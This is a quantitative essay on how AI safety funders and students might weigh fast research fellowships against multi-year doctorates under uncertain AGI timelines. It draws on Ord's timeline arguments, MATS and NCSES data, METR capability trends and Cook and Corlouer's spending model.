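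The example's weakest assumption is probably that the trainee would not have joined the field otherwise. If that is true of fewer than about one trainee in five, the researcher should have carried on with research. The example also leaves out the downsides of growth. Ord warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and new researchers already struggle to find experienced mentors.

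### A book that takes five years

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord lists completing a PhD and training promising students among the projects that produce results only after several years. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to having a real effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It equals the quick alternative in expected value if it would otherwise be 25% better. Ord used to think there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, but now thinks this argument was weaker than it seemed.

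The 80% figure is right for a book that achieves its purpose by the end of year five. But Ord values *The Precipice* largely because readers say it inspired them to work on these risks, and many of those readers need training before they can contribute. If training takes another three years, they can contribute only if AI hasn't arrived by the end of year eight. At the same annual chance of arrival, about 4.4%, the book's expected value falls to 70%.

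Ord also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. The chance of being too late can't explain so many changes of plan. At 4.4% a year, a wait of five to ten years leaves 64–80% of the value, so any slow option at least 1.6 times as good as the quick one would still be better. Ord says the best option is quite often several times better than the second best.

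The rest of the discount presumably comes from neglectedness. Ord expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later, which makes direct work more valuable now, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. If the slow option is typically three times as good, dropping it half the time implies a combined discount of about a factor of three. Someone who considers only the 80% would therefore choose slow projects too often.

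In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview published in August 2026, Ord weighs the 20% loss against projects with ten times the impact. Such a project is worth choosing unless the chance of being too late is above 90%. His examples include the field of AI governance, which was little more than an idea ten years earlier, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Giving What We Can had dozens of people working together after about five years and more than 10,000 members after 17 years.

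These are all successes, but someone choosing a project now has to allow for failure. If a project has a one-in-five chance of achieving ten times as much as the quick alternative and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected impact is only twice that of the alternative, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of being too late passes 50%. The history of Giving What We Can also suggests that much of the growth comes late, as in the last row of the table.

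### Who is neglecting what

Ord thinks the world does too little to prepare for early arrival. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should put more effort into preparing for it than the probability of early arrival alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for it. People already working on AI safety may have the opposite problem. They hedge strongly against early arrival, and Ord suspects that some are even betting on it. He is unsure, since nobody has a full picture of what the community is working on, and he told 80,000 Hours that governments were making the bigger mistake.

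One reader of *Broad Timelines* doubted that the safety community hedges enough. The reader argued that a lot of research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be plenty of time, and that almost none of it explains how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the community by what it talks about or by what it researches, since it could talk mostly about early arrival while much of its research would be useful only if AI came late.

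In the interview, Ord objected to advice that everyone should do only work that pays off within a year. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, hadn't heard advice quite that extreme. Ord accepted that it might be meant as a nudge, but worried about its effect on people such as professionals who need a year of training to move into AI policy.

Ord also defended slow research, using the example of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose team is looking for fundamentally different ways to align AI that offer stronger guarantees. Governments may be more likely to agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, if a safer route to the benefits of AI looks credible. A team that starts now has time to make a second approach work if its first fails, but one that waits until governments ask for a safer route may not. This need for serial depth gives some research students a reason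 to start early on work that will take years.

Ord thinks fear of regret also puts people off slow projects. An author who finishes a manuscript just as transformative AI arrives would feel terrible, but that doesn't show that writing the book was a bad decision. The written summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), favours a slow project with ten times the impact even if the expected loss is as much as 50%.

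### Replies to *Broad Timelines*

The most popular reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, who agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt made the same arguments about leverage as Levin, and also expected people to think more clearly about a near and concrete situation. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. At those odds, a five-year project keeps half its value, so it has to be twice as good as the alternative, though full automation may come earlier than the threshold Ord uses.

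Commenting on *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt also argued that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This seems likely to hold for training. People who take a three-month course in 2027 will still have the skills in 2035, but a doctoral programme founded in 2027 will have few graduates by 2030.

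Ord told 80,000 Hours that Greenblatt was right about nearly everything, and that the 20% calculation had left out the extra leverage of early work. But Ord didn't think the arguments applied to everyone. He thought someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035 should probably keep going, especially after spending a year working towards it. Ord would rather see people specialise, so that the community prepares for every plausible date and each person does what they are well placed to do.

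Another critic noted that two prominent forecasters see a roughly 50% or greater chance that AI will outperform top human experts within ten years, so a 20-year project would be unlikely to matter. If the chance is 50% in each decade, such a project keeps a quarter of its value and has to be four times as good as the alternative. This is a serious objection to some projects, but most of the ones Ord had in mind take five to ten years. A student found the essay heartening because people too young to contribute soon could still prepare in case such AI arrives late.

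### Was the 2014 advice right?

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett drew Effective Altruism Forum readers back to the 2014 essay and asked whether the movement had used its resources well since then. Readers were polled on whether it should have put more into community growth at the expense of research. One commenter, Mjreard, leaned slightly towards yes, arguing that the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand and had several times drained resources from projects that were growing well. But Mjreard was reluctant to criticise a fairly successful decade with confidence.

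A few comments are too little evidence to answer the question, and the poll covered the whole movement, not just AI safety. For AI safety, the advice looks fairly good in hindsight. At the rates in the invented example, a year spent training someone in 2014 would have produced about 21 researcher-years by 2026, most of them after the transformer appeared. A year of specialist research in 2014 would have had to anticipate the transformer. But those recruits needed a field to join, and early research helped create one.

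The same advice is worth less to someone starting now. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, only two years earlier than the survey median in the 2014 essay, but 12 years have passed since that essay. If AI arrived exactly on the median date, a year of training in 2014 would have yielded about 326 researcher-years by 2040, while a year of training in 2026 would yield about 21 by 2038. That is still a good return on one year, but it leaves much less room for slow training or for recruits who would have joined anyway.

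## Fellowships and doctorates: how long training takes and what it yields

The calculations so far have mostly used invented or guessed figures for how long training takes and how much it improves a researcher. Better figures exist for length and cost. Official statistics show how long a doctorate takes, and MATS, the research fellowship Kidd helps run, publishes its terms and some data on its alumni. But no study seems to have measured how much either route raises a given person's output, which a student would most like to know.

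### Length, cost and places

The MATS fellowship lasted 12 weeks in summer 2026. MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager. The autumn programme lasted ten weeks and offered a stipend of $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. Stipend and computing together come to $27,000 per fellow for the summer and about $30,000 for the autumn. Housing, staff and mentors' time would add a good deal to these totals.

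A doctorate takes much longer. NCSES, the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation, reports in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* that 1,772 people earned a computer science doctorate in the United States in 2024, and that their median time from starting the programme was 5.7 years. The median from the start of graduate school was 6.8 years, partly because some students first take a master's elsewhere. Lawsen's six years was therefore about right for the United States, though in some other countries a doctorate takes only three.

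These figures and NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026) come from an annual census of people who earn research doctorates. Because the census leaves out everyone who quits, 5.7 years is the typical time for those who finish, and the census doesn't measure a new student's chance of finishing. In science and engineering as a whole, the median fell only from 5.7 years in 2014 to 5.6 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. A student who starts in September 2027 and takes 5.7 years will finish around May 2033.

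| | MATS fellowship | US computer science doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10–12 weeks | 5.7 years (median) |
| Cost per person | $27,000–30,000 for stipend and computing | About $285,000, at the Center for AI Safety's assumed $50,000 a year |
| Places | About 120 in summer 2026 | 1,772 graduates in 2024, across all of computer science |
| Break-even gain, 10% annual chance of arrival | 2.5% (for 12 weeks) | 82% |

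The last row is for people who do no useful research during training and never retire. On those assumptions, almost any improvement justifies a fellowship. But the fellowship route takes longer than twelve weeks, because people also spend time preparing, applying and looking for a job afterwards. If all of that takes a year, the break-even gain is 11%, still far below the figure for a doctorate.

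The difference in cost may be smaller for a safety funder than it looks, because universities pay for much of a doctorate. Of the 2024 computer science graduates, 87% received tuition remission. One commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* called a doctorate the easiest source of research funding for someone who doesn't already have one, and added that students can take fellowships during it.

Doctoral places may be getting harder to find or less attractive. The number of people starting a full-time doctorate in science, engineering or health in the United States fell by 9.9% in 2025, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). Total doctoral enrolment was stable, so any fall in graduate numbers would take several years to appear.

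### Who gets a place

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS fellowship, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Most people therefore can't simply choose the fast route.

The selection process favours people who can already do research. MATS used AI to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and then to score the rest against written criteria. On the experimental research track, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience in a distant field counted 60% as much as directly relevant experience. About 600 people reached the last stage, in which mentors ranked the applicants to their projects.

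Good results among a fellowship's alumni are weak evidence that the fellowship caused them. Suppose 80% of fellows later work in AI safety, but 60% would have done so anyway. The fellowship has then added one safety researcher for every five fellows, whereas counting all the fellows who work in the field would give four. Some fellows are also doctoral students, so the same paper could count as evidence for both fellowships and doctorates.

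MATS could probably get a better estimate by comparing the later research of applicants who narrowly got a place with that of applicants who narrowly missed one, or by choosing between nearly equal applicants by lot and comparing the two groups. The difference would be much closer to what the fellowship adds.

Competition for places also affects how much a person contributes by accepting one. If a fellow turns down an offer, MATS can give the place to someone on the waiting list. If that person would have achieved 80% as much, the fellow's acceptance adds only 20% of what the fellow achieves. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues mostly against doctorates, but it counts in their favour that a doctoral student may take a place from someone with no interest in AI safety, and so add a person to the field, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher anyway.

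### What fellows do afterwards

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded startups in the field. Its 446 fellows over four years have co-authored more than 150 papers, or roughly one for every three fellows. MATS gives these figures in an advertisement for the programme, without explaining how it traced its alumni.

An earlier survey found a similar share. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, 72 alumni replied, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of them were working on alignment. The share among all alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if no one who didn't reply was working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. It may well be below 78%, because people with a job in the field are probably more willing to answer.

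It is also hard to say what counts as staying in AI safety. In the same 2024 analysis, MATS identified three alumni who had described their work as AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. Two were at Anthropic, one on the pretraining team and the other combining alignment and pretraining. The third was working on startups intended to improve safety.

A newer survey from the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, again from alumni who chose to reply. MATS analysed 106 of them by cohort. The combined cohort figures put 95% of these alumni at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies, so either the categories overlap heavily or the coding is faulty. The written conclusions also give a lower range for safety organisations, 50–80% or more. The survey is therefore not good evidence that retention has risen to 95%.

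The publication figures are more useful because they give some idea of how long fellows take to produce something. In the two most recent groups, 36% had published since the fellowship, compared with 77% in the earlier ones. Some of that difference is probably because papers take months to write and release, and the recent fellows had had less time. It seems safer to allow about a year between starting a fellowship and producing a first public result than to assume that output begins in week 13. Publication figures can also include work that isn't useful and miss useful work that is never published.

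MATS also asked alumni how the fellowship had helped. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. (The written conclusions list skills as less common than connections and CVs, which doesn't match these counts.) Of these benefits, only better skills clearly raise a researcher's output. A stronger CV may help one applicant get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had, so it can help the fellow a great deal while adding very little research to the field.

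### What doctoral students produce

There is even less evidence about research during a doctorate. The official statistics record when people graduate, but not whether their research was useful, and they don't separate AI safety from the rest of computer science. The Center for AI Safety's low weights for doctoral students were guesses. Lawsen's examples show that some students do important work, but not how many.

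*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives reasons to expect less from a doctorate than a student might hope. A student may see their supervisor only once a week and wait months to learn whether a project has worked, which slows learning. The strain can also harm mental health, which can reduce later productivity. The author regularly dropped ideas for experiments because they seemed to need too much computing power. However, the author told a commenter that access to computing was a medium-sized problem, since students can study the insides of small models, build benchmarks or probe existing models for weaknesses fairly cheaply. A student's output therefore depends a lot on the topic, and a fellowship's computing budget could help with a project that the university can't afford.

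Without a measured gain, a student can only check whether the required gain is plausible. A fellowship requires a small gain, which 12 weeks with a good mentor could easily provide. A doctorate would require a gain of 82% if the student produced nothing during it, or 41% if they worked at half of full output throughout.

### How much research AI can do

All of these figures assume that a trained researcher stays better than an untrained one. AI could change that, since it now does some research tasks as well as skilled people. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates models' time horizons on such tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI Can Now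 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement, with much weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal notes that the best model's designs were "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will catch up.

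The trend on checkable tasks looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

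METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with someone who lacks context, such as a new hire, so a long time horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace an experienced researcher for that many hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal company data to argue that real research is much harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's.

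AI can still speed up people who use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models with each other. Measuring how AI changes the value of training would require comparing how much it helps novices and experts.

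### If training goes out of date

A fellow can finish a 12-week course before AI time horizons double once. At the present rate, those horizons would double about 19 times during a 5.7-year doctorate. Nobody can sensibly extrapolate that far, but a doctoral student clearly has to guess much further ahead than a fellow about which skills will still matter.

The table shows how this affects the break-even gain. It assumes a 10% annual chance that transformative AI arrives, and adds a separate annual chance, starting now, that AI eliminates the advantage of training. After that, a trained researcher works at the level of an untrained one. As before, training is pure delay and nobody retires.

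| Annual chance that the advantage disappears | 12-week fellowship | 5.7-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 82% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 164% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 300% |

With a 10% chance, the gain that a fellowship has to provide doubles to 5%, which is still easy to reach. The doctorate would have to make the student four times as productive, a gain of 300%. If the student worked at half of full output during the doctorate, the required gain would fall to 150%, which is still hard to achieve.

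Which row applies depends on what the student mainly learns. By the time they graduate, AI may already do much of the work of writing and running experiments. METR's results suggest that knowing which experiments are worth running will stay valuable longer, though perhaps not until 2033.

### When juniors are no longer worth training

AI could also reduce the number of training places. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model a bargain in which juniors do routine work for an expert in exchange for training. AI can now do some of that work, so the expert has less reason to take on a junior.

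The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio. In one version of the paper, this is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In another, it is the value a graduate produces with AI's help divided by what AI produces alone. The two should be close, since that novice is barely better than AI. Garicano and Rayo show that if the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the arrangement collapse.

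A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose the junior has no money, so the expert keeps everything the junior produces until training ends after T years. If the expert taught everything on the first day, the junior would leave and use the skills elsewhere. The expert therefore teaches gradually, so that staying is always worth at least as much as leaving. If both discount the future at a rate r, the junior's skill after t years can be at most e^(−r(T − t)) times a graduate's.

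The junior then starts with e^(−rT) of full skill, where r is the discount rate and T is the length of training, and the expert's profit is proportional to T × e^(−rT). Profit is highest when T = 1/r, so the junior finishes training e (about 2.7) times as productive as on the first day. At a discount rate of 20% a year, training lasts five years.

If AI is less productive than that first-day junior, nothing has to change. But if a graduate produces only twice as much as AI, the expert has to bring the junior up to half of full skill at once for the junior to be of any use. That leaves less to teach, so training falls from five years to about three and a half. If a graduate produces one and a half times as much as AI, training falls to two years.

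The model fits doctorates better than fellowships. Many doctoral students help with their supervisor's research in return for training and funding, so a professor who can get the same help from AI may take fewer of them. MATS, by contrast, pays its fellows and doesn't need to profit from their work. Training can still be useful for AI safety when the ratio is below e. A graduate twice as productive as AI may be well worth having, but someone other than the expert might have to pay for the training.

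### When supervisors become more valuable

The ratio can also rise. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that the question is whether the floor or the ceiling is growing faster. AI raises the floor by doing more on its own and the ceiling by helping trained people do more. In METR's results, the floor is high for coding and optimisation, where models often match skilled people. The floor is still low for designing useful tests of AI systems, so the ratio for that work could be far above e.

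Economic research on other occupations suggests the same. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, and people with that expertise earn more. If it removes the most expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work and wages tend to fall. AI safety would follow the first pattern if AI ran the experiments and people chose them, and the second if AI became better at choosing them.

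Garicano (2025) argues in *AI and the Future of Talent* that AI can turn small advantages in expert judgement into enormous value. A research lead who directs hundreds of AI agents affects far more experiments than one who directs three students. But if AI multiplies everyone's output equally, the trained researcher's percentage lead stays the same. Training still benefits from timing, because the student gives up years of work with today's AI and gains years of work with better AI. If AI doubles every researcher's output from the day the student graduates, the break-even gain for a 5.7-year doctorate falls from 82% to 41%.

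People still have to become experts before they can supervise. Many beginners learn by doing the routine work that AI does best, and Garicano notes growing concern that entry-level programming jobs are disappearing. A student who leaves all of that work to AI may graduate sooner but with less of the judgement that would have made them valuable.

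## Dividing a training budget between fast and slow routes

A student has to pick one route, but a funder can pay for some people to take fellowships and others to take doctorates. Whether a funder should fund both depends on how the value of research grows with the amount done, and on how much other people will do.

### An invented budget

Suppose a funder can pay for a fixed number of training places, which cost the same on either route. Someone on the fast route is ready after six months and then produces one unit of research a year. Someone on the slow route is ready after five years and then produces four units a year. AI arrives after 2, 6 or 15 years, with equal probability, and research after that is worth nothing. The table shows units of research per place for three ways of spending the budget.

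| AI arrives after | All fast | All slow | 13% slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 6 years | 5.5 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 15 years | 14.5 | 40 | 17.8 |
| Average | 7.17 | 14.67 | 8.14 |

If value is proportional to output, the whole budget should go to the slow route, which yields about twice as much on average. Slow trainees need to be only 95% more productive than fast ones to break even (21.5 ÷ 11 = 1.95). Splitting the budget doesn't help, because each place moved to the slow route adds 7.5 units on average.

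The slow route is 1.5 units behind the fast route at each of the two earlier dates and 25.5 units ahead if AI takes 15 years, so it is better on average if the chance of AI taking that long is more than about 6%.

Equal costs are a big assumption, because the fast route yields more per dollar if a slow place costs more than about twice as much as a fast one. A doctorate costs several times as much as a fellowship, but somebody also has to pay the fellow's salary for the next five years. A funder who will pay that salary should include it in the cost of the fast route, and may then find that the fast route costs more.

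### Diminishing returns as a reason to hedge

The answer changes if the first few units of research are worth more than later ones. On Cotton-Barratt's rule, value rises with the logarithm of the total, so going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from 20 to 40. If s is the share of the budget spent on the slow route, the funder should choose s to maximise the sum of the logarithms of output at the three dates:

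**ln(1.5 − 1.5s) + ln(5.5 − 1.5s) + ln(14.5 + 25.5s)**

The sum is highest when s is about 0.13, so only about 13% of the budget goes to the slow route. An all-slow budget would produce no research if AI arrived after two years. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no amount of research at the later dates could make up for that.

This reason to hedge differs from the one in Kidd's advice for risk-averse students. The funder is still maximising expected value, and spreads the money only because a unit of research does more good where research is scarce.

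The exact split matters fairly little unless the slow route gets most of the budget. Spending everything on the fast route is as bad as losing 1% of the research at every date, and an even split is as bad as losing 8%, but putting 90% into the slow route is as bad as losing 43%.

The shape of the curve matters far more. In an essay on research fields, Cotton-Barratt argues for a "law of logarithmic returns", under which a field whose resources grow exponentially makes progress at a steady rate. One example is drug approvals in the United States, which have risen roughly linearly while spending on research has grown exponentially. However, Cotton-Barratt expects the law to break down in very young fields, where returns may be higher, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. (Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate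 contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress.)

If value rises with the square root of output, the best share of the budget for the slow route in the invented example is 88% rather than 13%. Both this curve and the one that gives 13% have diminishing returns, and AI safety is young enough that either could be right, so the 13% figure is not a recommendation.

### When other people are already doing research

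The example so far assumes that the trainees are the only researchers. If there are also five working researchers for every training place, each producing one unit a year, they will have produced 10, 30 or 75 units per place by the time AI arrives, depending on the date. Value still rises with the logarithm of the total, but the funder should again spend everything on the slow route. Even if AI arrives after two years, the working researchers will have produced some research whatever the funder does, so there is less reason to spend on the fast route.

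| Working researchers per training place | Best share for the slow route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 100% |

The slow route still wins, but it needs stronger conditions than when value was proportional to output. For a programme too small to change the field's total noticeably, an extra unit of research is worth 1/10 if AI arrives after two years, 1/30 after six and 1/75 after 15. Added up across the dates, a fast place is worth 0.53 and a slow place 0.67. To break even, slow trainees have to be about 3.2 times as productive as fast ones, instead of 1.95 times. The slow route also needs the 15-year date to have a probability of at least 23%, instead of 6%, if the remaining probability is divided equally between the other two dates.

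The threshold is higher because an early unit is worth 7.5 times as much as a late one. Levin used this argument from neglect to justify a higher weight for early years. A logarithm already accounts for neglect, so including neglect in the leverage weight as well would count it twice.

If the field is growing, slow trainees have to be even more productive to justify the wait, because more of the field's research happens late. If the field has always grown by 21% a year, the rate fitted to the 2025 headcount, and research already done counts towards the total, slow trainees have to be about four times as productive as fast ones, so the two routes in the example tie. At 26% a year, they have to be 4.9 times as productive, and the fast route is better for a small programme.

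In each of these cases, the small programme should put its whole budget into one route. The field may still need to hedge, because only the field's combined choices determine whether any research is done if AI comes early. A fellowship with 20 places doesn't need to set up a doctoral programme to balance its portfolio, but it should ask which kind of researcher the field will be shorter of.

If every programme does this, the field can end up hedged without anyone planning it. In the original example, an extra place is worth the same on both routes when the slow share is 13%. Below that share, the next programme does more good by funding slow training, and above it by funding fast training. This works only if the programmes share a goal and a forecast, and count people still in training. A funder who counts only working researchers could keep paying for doctorates for five years before noticing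 there are too many. If Ord is right that the safety community already leans heavily towards early arrival, the next place probably does more good on the slow route.

Cotton-Barratt tried to quantify a similar choice in 2015, comparing work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the following 50. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the inputs. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, work on early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant, and late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work on early arrival 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late arrival.

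A second version assumed that today's work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase now is still a 1% increase whenever AI comes. The calculation then uses the amount of work already done instead of the total amount of future work. The late problem had received three times as much work, so the ratio of early to late value was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Training researchers who will train others is closer to this version.

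The individual estimates varied so much that the ratio in the first version is about 0.1 using everyone's lowest figures and about 150 using everyone's highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity of one kind will often beat a typical one of the other. A funder comparing an excellent doctoral programme with a mediocre fellowship can probably use that conclusion more easily than the percentages above.

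### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), the most developed published calculation of this kind, examines how quickly funders should spend the money they have set aside for AI risk. Its model treats all of that money as belonging to one funder, who each year divides it between research, influence over how AGI is developed, and savings. Research includes skilled researchers as well as technical knowledge.

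Yearly spending has diminishing returns, so doubling it makes the stock of research grow only 23% faster and the stock of influence 15% faster. Research also loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in less than three years, for instance because other companies overtake the ones the funder had influence over. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, and this rate gradually falls towards 8.5%.

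The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, and the chance that AGI goes well depends on S through an S-shaped curve:

**Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))**

S₀ is the preparedness at which the chance of success reaches one half, and l sets how steep the curve is. At low preparedness, extra work hardly helps. It helps most near S₀ and then less and less. The funder's aim is to maximise the chance of success averaged over all the dates on which AGI might arrive:

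**U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt**

Here p(t) is the timeline distribution and d is a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer searched by computer for the best spending schedule. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder would spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Their text gives more than one figure for two of the hard cases.

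| Median AGI date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% a year, which was less than the best schedule spent in every case. In the medium case with a 2030 median, the best schedule did 39% better than spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it did less than 2% better.

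In the hard column, where the curve is S-shaped, the funder spends quickly if AGI is probably near, to get as far up the curve as possible. If AGI is probably decades away, it is better to save and reach the steep part later, because early spending would leave the funder on the flat part at the bottom. With a logarithmic curve, the first unit is always worth the most, so this reason to wait disappears.

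In a follow-up, Cook treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain and looked for a schedule that worked well across their possible values. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are nearer the bottom of the original range, though they come from only a few simulations.

Some of the inputs soon went out of date. More than half of the wealth counted in the estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after publication. In the model, a funder with much less money should spend a smaller share of it each year.

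### Trammell's objections

The economist Philip Trammell, who had built his own models of when philanthropists should spend, thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controlled the whole AI safety budget. But after a quick read, he thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

Trammell's example was an error of units. The model's answer about when to spend depends on the unit in which money is measured, and it shouldn't. The model allows for a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend some of the remaining money. Research spending of x is worth x^0.3 before the alarm and x^0.05 during it. Suppose the funder spends $100 million. If x is measured in millions of dollars, it is 100, and spending before the alarm is worth 3.2 times as much as spending during it. In dollars, x is 100 million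 and the ratio is 100. In billions, x is 0.1 and spending during the alarm is worth more.

Cook accepted the point but noted that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the error doesn't affect them. Cook proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying one of them by a constant. In a later comment, Cook called the original treatment "subtly problematic" and had still not calculated corrected results.

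The error leaves one finding in doubt. Cook and Corlouer had reported, to their surprise, that a fire alarm raises the best spending rate before it happens. But in reply to Trammell, Cook wrote that if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm, the current spending rate in the main results is probably too high. That seems more sensible, since having good uses for money later is normally a reason to save some.

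Trammell also objected to the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders and AI developers will respond, which makes the problem a strategic game and much harder to solve. Cook thought the assumption was a fair approximation, because people working on AI risk share a goal and their work probably has little effect on what AI companies do.

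A shared goal only partly resolves the objection, because two funders who both want AGI to go well may still disagree about when it will arrive. The one who expects it late can leave early-arrival work to the other, and each may end up spending partly to offset what the other does.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was probably that it leaves out research by people the funder doesn't pay. Their rough view was that a little outside research can be ignored and a lot makes the funder's own schedule unimportant. But the way a training budget is divided can still matter when there is a lot of outside research. In the invented example, outside researchers raise the best share for the slow route from 13% to 100%. The funder's contribution becomes a smaller part of the total, but choosing the wrong route still wastes a fifth of that contribution (0.53 against 0.67).

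### What carries over from money to people

The rates of 5–35% don't carry over to training because, as Cook has pointed out, the model includes money, research and influence but not labour. A funder can save unspent money and earn interest on it, but a researcher can't save an idle year for later. Slow training is the nearest equivalent to saving, since it gives up output now for more later, but a funder can't take back the money invested in a half-finished doctorate, as they could with savings.

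The difference matters most if there is a warning. A funder with savings could pay for 12-week fellowships as soon as it became clear that AGI was a year away, but a new doctoral programme would be useless by then. This gives a funder some reason to pay for slow training now and keep money in reserve for fast training. It is unclear how much fast training it could buy at short notice. One reader of Cook and Corlouer suggested that funders might run out of good projects, whereas the model assumes an endless supply of gradually worse ones. A shortage of mentors would probably limit fellowships.

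The S-shaped curve does carry over, and it gives another reason to hedge. In the extreme case, success requires a fixed amount of research and anything less is useless. The table uses the invented example again, without an existing field, and shows the number of arrival dates at which each budget would succeed.

| Research needed | All fast | All slow | 30% slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
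| 5 units | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 20 units | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A funder who knew how hard the problem was could choose the fast route for an easy problem or the slow route for a hard one. A funder who doesn't know does best with a mixture, which here matches the better route in every row, though it won't always. Cotton-Barratt's logarithm also comes from not knowing how hard the problem is, so the two reasons for hedging are closely related.

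Cook and Corlouer's second model represents training more closely. The community has a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and can use them up to do direct work that soon goes out of date. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first. With a median of 2030, it uses 5–10%. In every case, the most intense direct work comes after the most likely arrival date, because the stock is growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling.

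One reader found this result so counterintuitive that it might count against the model. The result depends partly on the timeline distribution, which gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that a more realistic chance would raise early spending. The model also overstates how much is lost when people do direct work, because trained researchers who spend a year on experiments keep their skills and usually improve them.

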